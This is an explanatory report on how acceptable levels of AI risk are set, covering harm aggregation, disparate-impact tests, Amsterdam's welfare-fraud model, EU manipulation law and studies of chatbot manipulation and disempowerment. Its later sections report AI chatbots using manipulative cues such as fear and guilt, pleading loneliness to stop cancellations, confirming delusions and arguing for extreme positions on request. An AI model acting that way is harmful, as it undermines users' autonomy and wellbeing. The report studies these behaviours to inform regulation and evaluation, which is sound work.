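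The provider has more choices when the evidence is uncertain. It can use the lower end of a confidence interval and say it wants to avoid unnecessary regulation, whereas a cautious provider would use the upper end. None of these choices is obviously wrong by itself, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find no errors.

Gasiola and colleagues don't think any one interpretation of probability suits every case, and they recommend requiring estimates under several. This would make risk hacking harder, provided that someone other than the provider chooses which estimates to require. The provider would also have to fix its criterion, in the same units as the estimates, before seeing the results. Otherwise it could report all the estimates and apply its criterion to the lowest.

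### Can many slight harms outweigh a grave one?

A severity-first rule can ignore a slight harm however many people suffer it, while expected risk adds up every slight harm. Suppose a chatbot provider is considering a safety check that would briefly interrupt many users but prevent one suicide a year. The choice between the two rules depends partly on whether any number of irritated users would justify leaving the check out.

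According to full aggregation, a large enough number of mild headaches is worse than one death. Norcross defends this view with a chain of comparisons in which one death is less bad than a large enough number of mutilations, which are less bad than an even larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from each link to the next, the death must be less bad than some number of headaches. Norcross adds that most people already accept such trade-offs, since they think it is sometimes right to raise a speed limit even though a few more people will die and everyone else will only gain more convenient travel.

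The main objection to adding up harms across people is that nobody suffers the total. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) wrote that the discomfort of many people with minor headaches "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". The objection applies only when the harms fall on different people. A thousand slight harms to one user can add up to a grave one, so the provider needs to know how its million slight harms are distributed among users.

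Taurek rejected aggregation even for equal harms, denying that the deaths of five people are worse than the death of one other person. A provider would find this hard to accept. It implies that if the provider could fix either a fault that makes five people wrongly lose their jobs or one that does the same to 50,000 others, the larger number would be no reason to fix the second.

Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, examines another objection to Taurek's view, a logical one. If numbers don't count, saving Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. By transitivity, saving Aaron alone should be as good as saving both. But Taurek has to agree that saving both is better, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. Muñoz concludes that Taurek's view can't be reconciled with transitivity, but could survive without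 it if the value of an outcome has a separate dimension for each person.

Limited aggregation is a compromise in which only comparable harms count against each other. Frances Kamm's version holds that some losses are too small to consider when someone else has much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this idea into a procedure. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, then chooses the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest combined strength.

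Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, also offers a test for which claims to discard. A person may use their own resources to save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to save themselves from a headache. On this test, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% thought neither could outweigh a death, and 4% thought both could. Supporters disagree about where to draw the line. Kamm, for example, thinks paraplegia isn't always comparable to death. The line would be harder still to draw for a lost job or a year of secret monitoring.

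The main objection to limited aggregation comes from *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017). A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from a mild impairment or 10 people from a severe one. These harms are comparable, so the crew should save the 100. Then the crew learns that the larger group also includes someone who is dying. If the crew measures every claim against the strongest one, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too slight compared with death. The 10 severe impairments are comparable with death, so they still count, and together they outweigh the one death. The crew must now save the 10 instead, because the larger group includes a dying person.

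The crew could instead compare each claim only with those in the other group, but Tomlin shows that identical claims would then count in one group but not in the other. A provider choosing which of two faults to fix would have the same problem, because most faults harm some people slightly and others badly.

Even so, limited aggregation gives the most plausible answer to the question about the safety check, where the harms differ greatly in severity. But whether a harm is too slight to count depends on what it is weighed against, so limited aggregation doesn't support ignoring slight harms in general. For example, millions of small invasions of privacy may count for nothing against a life, but they count in full against a slightly better advertisement.

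### Small chances of grave harm

These views were designed for harms that are certain. When a harm is only probable, a provider also has to decide whether a tiny chance of death counts as a slight harm or a grave one. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) gives an example in which 100 Texans will certainly die unless someone saves them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Removing the risk in New York would save 800 lives on average. But if one discounts each New Yorker's claim by the probability of death, that claim may become too weak to count against a Texan's, and then the number of New Yorkers at risk makes no difference.

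Francis thinks this is a mistake because probability affects how much a claim weighs, while the harm itself determines whether the claim counts at all. The New Yorkers' claims are about death, so they count, and together they outweigh the Texans'. If he is right, a chatbot provider can't ignore a 1 in 1 million chance of a user's suicide just because a few other users are certain to suffer a grave harm.

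The choice of event matters here too. Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that it seems right to accept a low enough risk of one death to spare enough people a headache, but that anyone who keeps making this choice will eventually cause a death. The paper asks whether it can still be permissible to continue. A driver may make such a choice a few thousand times in a lifetime, while the chatbot in the example makes 100 million a day.

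## How much discrimination has been treated as acceptable?

A bank that wrongly refuses 6% of creditworthy women and 2% of creditworthy men has to decide how large a gap it can accept. Discrimination has the longest record of numerical thresholds of any non-physical harm, mostly in hiring. US agencies have used a threshold since 1978 to flag possible discrimination, not to set an amount that employers may commit. European courts have avoided setting a number.

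### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work. In 1978 it and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The rule compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each group, called the selection rate. According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

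A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced a gap. The usual version divides the gap between two groups' selection rates by the gap that chance typically produces, to give a number called z. If the groups have equal chances of selection, z will reach 1.96 about 5% of the time. The two tests can disagree, as in these invented figures.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio of rates | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
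|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.89 | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,750 of 10,000 | 0.95 | Passes | 3.54 | Yes |

The first employer could have passed the four-fifths rule by selecting one more woman, which would have raised the ratio to 0.83. Chance would almost never produce the second employer's gap of 250 people, even though that employer's ratio looks harmless.

Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. A smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant, but the guidelines don't define practical significance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of real hiring algorithms, uses the four-fifths ratio to define practical significance and also requires z to be at least 1.96. Neither employer in the table would fail this combined test.

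Statistical significance depends on sample size, so almost any gap will be significant for a provider with millions of applicants and almost none will be for one that tests few people. The guidelines partly remove the incentive to keep poor records by allowing the agencies to infer adverse impact when an employer has no data and employs unusually few people from a group.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. The bank approves 94% of creditworthy women and 98% of creditworthy men, a ratio of 0.96, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But it refuses creditworthy women three times as often as creditworthy men (6% against 2%).

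A provider that supplies many employers can also hide gaps by combining their figures. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each fails the rule, but the combined selection rate is 40% for both men and women. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found overall ratios above 0.8 for every racial group, but recommends analysing each position separately. Because some results will look significant by chance when so many tests are run, it also reports results with a statistical correction.

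### What the tests are for

In the US, a claimant challenging a neutral-looking employment practice must first show that the particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If this defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

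Both statistical tests belong to the first step, so an employer that fails them hasn't necessarily broken the law. Passing them doesn't permit discrimination either. It is unlawful for a manager to reject even one woman because of her sex, even if women have the higher selection rate overall.

An employer can also break the law by reacting to a racial gap in test results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than others. The pass rates fell far short of the four-fifths rule. The Supreme Court still held that discarding the results was racial discrimination, because the gap alone didn't give the city strong enough grounds to expect to lose a disparate-impact case. A provider that adjusted its scores by race just to reach a ratio of 0.8 could face a similar claim.

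Computer scientists have often taken the four-fifths rule more literally. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) defines disparate impact using a version of the rule, though it acknowledges that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse a disparity. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating the rule as the legal test. A provider that used 0.8 as its risk acceptability criterion would accept unjustified disparities when the ratio of selection rates was above 0.8 and reject justified ones when it was below.

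### US law at the end of 2026

The federal government is abandoning the approach behind the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will choose staff by race to balance the numbers. Under its interpretation, the law forbids only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

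Under this interpretation, a recruitment provider could defend a large gap as long as its scores were plausibly connected to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that what matters about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. The disagreement is mainly about whether an unjustified disparity is wrong in itself or only as evidence of a hidden motive. A law that addressed only motive would miss the bias that a model picks up from old hiring records.

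In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had already given up disparate-impact cases in August.

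These decisions change enforcement more than the law. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The guidelines never had the force of a statute, because the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't end private claims or claims under state law.

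State and city rules also still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits must include ratios like those in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

The Supreme Court may change the federal position further. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports a claim that a Maryland school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A lower court dismissed the case because these children were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, and its ruling could also affect employment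 law.

### Why EU law has no fixed figure

EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice left the decision to the British courts, but said these figures didn't appear to show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it lasted for a long time. The House of Lords later found that the gap had persisted, but the government had justified the rule.

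The four-fifths rule does not account for how long a gap lasts. Duration matters for AI because a model can apply the same bias every day until someone replaces it.

European judges also vary the statistic they use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites two cases. In *Elbal Moreno* (2012), a Spanish pension rule would have required a woman who cleaned for four hours a week to work for 100 years before she qualified. The Court of Justice looked at who was disadvantaged rather than comparing success rates, and relied on the fact that at least 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women. In *Bilka* (1986), the court held that an employer could justify excluding part-time workers from a pension only if the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary.

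*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) concludes that this case law depends too much on context to be turned into a single test that software could apply. It suggests that providers instead give courts a standard set of statistics comparing a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, after taking account of legitimate factors such as the job applied for. This would make cases easier to compare, but judges would still decide how large a disparity is too large, so a provider couldn't know in advance whether its system would pass.

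EU law allows few justifications for direct discrimination, such as openly treating men and women differently, and does not accept statistical accuracy as one. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the individual decisions were right. Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, but errors are more common in group A. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the applications with errors and 20% of those without.

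| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applications without errors | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flagged applications | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
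| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

The model's error rates are identical for the two groups, but a flag is much less reliable for group B. If b is the base rate (the share of applications with errors), t the share of these that the model flags, and f the share of correct applications that it flags, then:

Share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + tb]

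If t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the result must differ too, unless the model never flags a correct application or never catches an error. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that an imperfect model cannot avoid this conflict when base rates differ. A more accurate model could narrow all the gaps, but the provider must still choose which gaps its criterion will limit.

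The base rates may themselves reflect discrimination. If investigators search group A's bank statements more thoroughly, they will find more errors there, and the data will make group A look less honest than it is.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this choice when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately than its caseworkers did, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality.

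Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its data. The original model gave the following results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
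| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city sensibly wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so it chose the second measure. But wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged. Lighthouse's figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, against 47% of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had about a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

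To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities who had made errors and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the system then treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

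The correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the fourth measure and made full-time parents even more likely to be wrongly flagged compared with other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but still discriminate against migrant women. Such biases are hard to find because combining five characteristics with two values each gives 32 subgroups to check.

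In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The table shows who was most likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what did the screening | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as likely) |
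| Corrected model, in tests | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

Accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse published its code and data, so its account is easier to check, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

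The bias analysis could well have been inconclusive. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4). The city would have needed about 1,500 people of each sex for the same gap to be significant.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project's staff wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city had spent roughly €500,000 by the time the project stopped.

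### "No worse than human caseworkers"

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has pointed out that the decision sent applicants back to caseworkers whose screening was also biased. An alternative would have been to accept the model if it was no worse than the caseworkers it replaced, much as the railway rule GAMAB compares a new system with an old one.

This criterion is hard to apply when the old and new biases affect different people. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 6% of women and 4% of men, while a model wrongly flags 4% of women and 6% of men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the total number of mistakes and the gap between the groups stay the same, so the model is no worse overall. But it makes innocent men 50% more likely to face an investigation. The city could instead require that no group be worse off than before, but this would rule out a model that wrongly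 flagged 1% of women and 4.1% of men, even though it would make about half as many mistakes as the caseworkers.

The comparison also requires good data on the caseworkers. Amsterdam measured their bias before the pilot, which few organisations do. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. But Lighthouse notes that Amsterdam could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers during the live pilot, because the model had replaced their screening. The pilot model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, but nobody could establish whether its bias was larger.

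Matching the caseworkers does not make a model's discrimination acceptable either. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The council also objected that it was disproportionate to screen everyone's data to catch the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent. Comparing error rates cannot address that objection. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that in 2020 a Dutch court found SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, unlawful because of its effect on private life.

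A model can also do more damage than people with the same average bias. If caseworkers have different prejudices, an applicant may be luckier with the next one, but a model will treat the same application the same way each time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examines "systemic rejection", a particular concern when many employers use the same vendor's algorithm.

The human baseline is still worth measuring, because an organisation that tests only the model may reject it in favour of a human process that discriminates more. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

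## Where have limits been set for manipulation and loss of autonomy?

Amsterdam could look for discrimination by comparing how its model treated different groups, but manipulation can rarely be measured this way. Advertisers, doctors and friends all try to change people's minds, and there is no agreed line between persuading people and manipulating them, or between helping them and making them dependent. People may not notice that they are being manipulated or becoming dependent, or may not mind. Most existing limits avoid the problem by requiring some further harm, such as damage to someone's health or savings.

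### Rival definitions

The companion chatbot in the earlier example pleads loneliness to stop users cancelling. A user may know that it is software and that the company designed the plea to keep subscribers, but still feel guilty and go on paying €10 a month.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, so a plea that the user sees through would not count. Noggle thinks manipulating someone means inducing a "faulty mental state", and guilt towards a piece of software probably is one. Klenk (2022) thinks manipulators don't care whether their method gives people good reasons, and don't always hide it. On that view, the plea would be manipulation if the company chose it only because it works.

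*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. According to the paper, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them without anyone intending it.

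Loss of autonomy is just as hard to define. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman lets a chatbot write all her messages to her partner. The messages express what she means, but after a year she can no longer write them herself. If autonomy is the ability to make decisions and act on them, she has lost some of it. Sharma and colleagues probably wouldn't call her disempowered, because they count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they don't count sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

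The two definitions can also conflict in the opposite way. Someone who could write to the council herself about a plan to clear a forest might ask an AI to do it to save time. If the letter misstates her view, Sharma and colleagues count her as disempowered, although she has lost no ability.

User feedback alone is not enough to determine which conversations are acceptable. In user feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A provider that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore judge these conversations to be better than average.

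### What Article 5 bans

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are true:

1. **Supply or use.** Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so the ban covers deployers as well as providers.
2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
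3. **Distortion.** The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group. Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour.
4. **Impaired decision.** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
5. **Significant harm.** This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

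Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use a particular technique or impair anyone's decision. A system that finds people in debt and pushes them into ruinous loans could break this rule even if everything it told them was true.

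The companion chatbot's plea may satisfy the first four conditions of Article 5(1)(a), depending on the definition of manipulation, but losing €10 a month is hardly significant harm. If the same plea led a pensioner to spend her savings on virtual gifts, the ban would probably apply.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions, though the law firm Wiggin points out that the guidelines are not binding. One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban doesn't apply to it because the Commission doesn't regard the discomfort of quitting as significant harm. The example makes sense as health policy, but it also means a system may influence people subconsciously if the result is good for them.

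### Manipulation that harms only autonomy

A recital to the Act, which helps courts interpret it, says that significant harms include, in particular, sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. If a chatbot tricks someone into voting for a different party but doesn't affect their health or finances, then on a narrow reading they have suffered no significant harm.

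The words "in particular" allow a broader reading, in which losing control over an important decision is itself a significant harm. The fourth condition already requires an impaired decision, but under this reading the fifth could still distinguish important decisions from trivial ones, such as which soap to buy. However, the smoking example suggests that the Commission looks mainly at what happens to people after the decision. Akbulut and colleagues also interpret Article 5 as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

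Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, whether or not they cause significant harm. The man who pays €10 a month may therefore have a better case under consumer law than under the AI Act. But the directive covers only commercial decisions, so it wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot manipulated into changing her vote or leaving her partner.

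Most companion chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so Article 9's duty to judge the remaining risk doesn't apply to them.

### The code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones. Providers commit to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable.

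Like ISO 14971, the code leaves companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Companies are expected to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, but the code doesn't specify how persuasive a model has to be to reach the top tier. Because the code focuses on large-scale harm, it isn't designed to address a chatbot that makes users dependent unless this happens to a great many people.

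### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains one of the few published thresholds for manipulation. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

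The procedure has two stages:

- **Below the level.** Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable. It tests the model against a lower "alert threshold", which is supposed to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.
- **At the level.** The company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. It needs evidence that its safeguards work, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

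At the second stage, the framework defines an acceptable model as one whose risk the safeguards have made acceptable. This is circular, but the framework also lists factors to consider, including how widely the company will release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what rival models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, releasing another is likely to add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

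The framework has a lower tier for biological and similar weapons, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such tier for manipulation, although the company says its other safety practices deal with less severe risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

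Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. It recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative methods, and the others read flashcards arguing for one side. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed participants' beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that the results were not close to the alert threshold. In its account of the results, the company doesn't say where that threshold is.

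Finding no significant difference is fairly weak evidence in a study of this size. If 210 people talked to each of two models and the older one changed the minds of 30%, the newer one would have to change the minds of about 39% for the difference to be statistically significant.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, more often than its predecessor, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade anyone. This increase in process harm didn't affect whether the risk was acceptable, because the framework "focuses on outcome harms" and the company saw no sign that the extra cues made the model more effective.

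Google DeepMind still assesses manipulation in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it under xAI's own framework.

### Limits on attempts

A company could instead limit how often a model tries to persuade people of certain positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had judged acceptable three months earlier, complied with almost every request without any jailbreaking.

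External testers working for Google had sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The two results could both be right, because the average over many different prompts can be low even if one type of request nearly always succeeds.

A limit on persuasion attempts is easy to check and doesn't require a definition of manipulation, since persuading someone to join a terrorist group is wrong even if the model uses only honest arguments. Kowal and colleagues show that a near-zero rate of attempts is achievable. But such a limit can cover only the few conclusions that nobody should argue for. It wouldn't apply to investment advice, where a model may use manipulative methods to argue for an acceptable conclusion.

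### What the experiments measure

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of manipulation, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their opinion. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. For the rest, they didn't mention such cues and told it not to deceive anyone.

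Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.

In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds about policy, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Limiting either manipulative cues or a model's influence therefore wouldn't necessarily reduce the other.

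Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, so a model that passes a test in one country may fail it in another.

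Akbulut and colleagues report influence as an odds ratio, which is the odds that people change their minds after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. A threshold set as an odds ratio would depend heavily on the cards, as these invented figures show.

| | Changed their minds after talking to the model | Changed their minds after reading cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
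| Dull cards | 40% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Persuasive cards | 40% | 35% | 1.2 |

The model is equally influential in both rows, but a limit of 2 would rule it out only in the first. This matters in practice because the cards in the health experiments were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective there.

A more basic problem is that the experiments measure all persuasion, not just manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who discussed the investments may simply have understood them better. They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information it gave. A low limit on belief change would therefore restrict good teaching as well as manipulation.

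The rate of manipulative cues is a better measure of harm to autonomy, and a provider can estimate it before release. But the figure of 8.8% comes from a model with a hidden goal, so it doesn't show how often cues occur in ordinary use. It also depends on which cues the researchers count. They counted eight, including appeals to fear, but a doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate statistics may be giving him a good reason to stop.

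### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, one Claude model removed irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
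|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI doesn't correct a minor error | It supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion | It becomes the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it |
| Distorted actions | The user asks about minor decisions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

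A severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates of severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions were lower but still above 1 in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A provider whose users mostly write code could therefore report a low average even though users who ask about their relationships face a much higher risk.

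A rate per conversation can again look reassuring, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day is 76,000.

These figures describe potential rather than actual harm. Two of the three scales mainly measure how much a user delegates, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people can delegate without being disempowered. They therefore looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI wrote and saying "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something rarely return to tell the chatbot.

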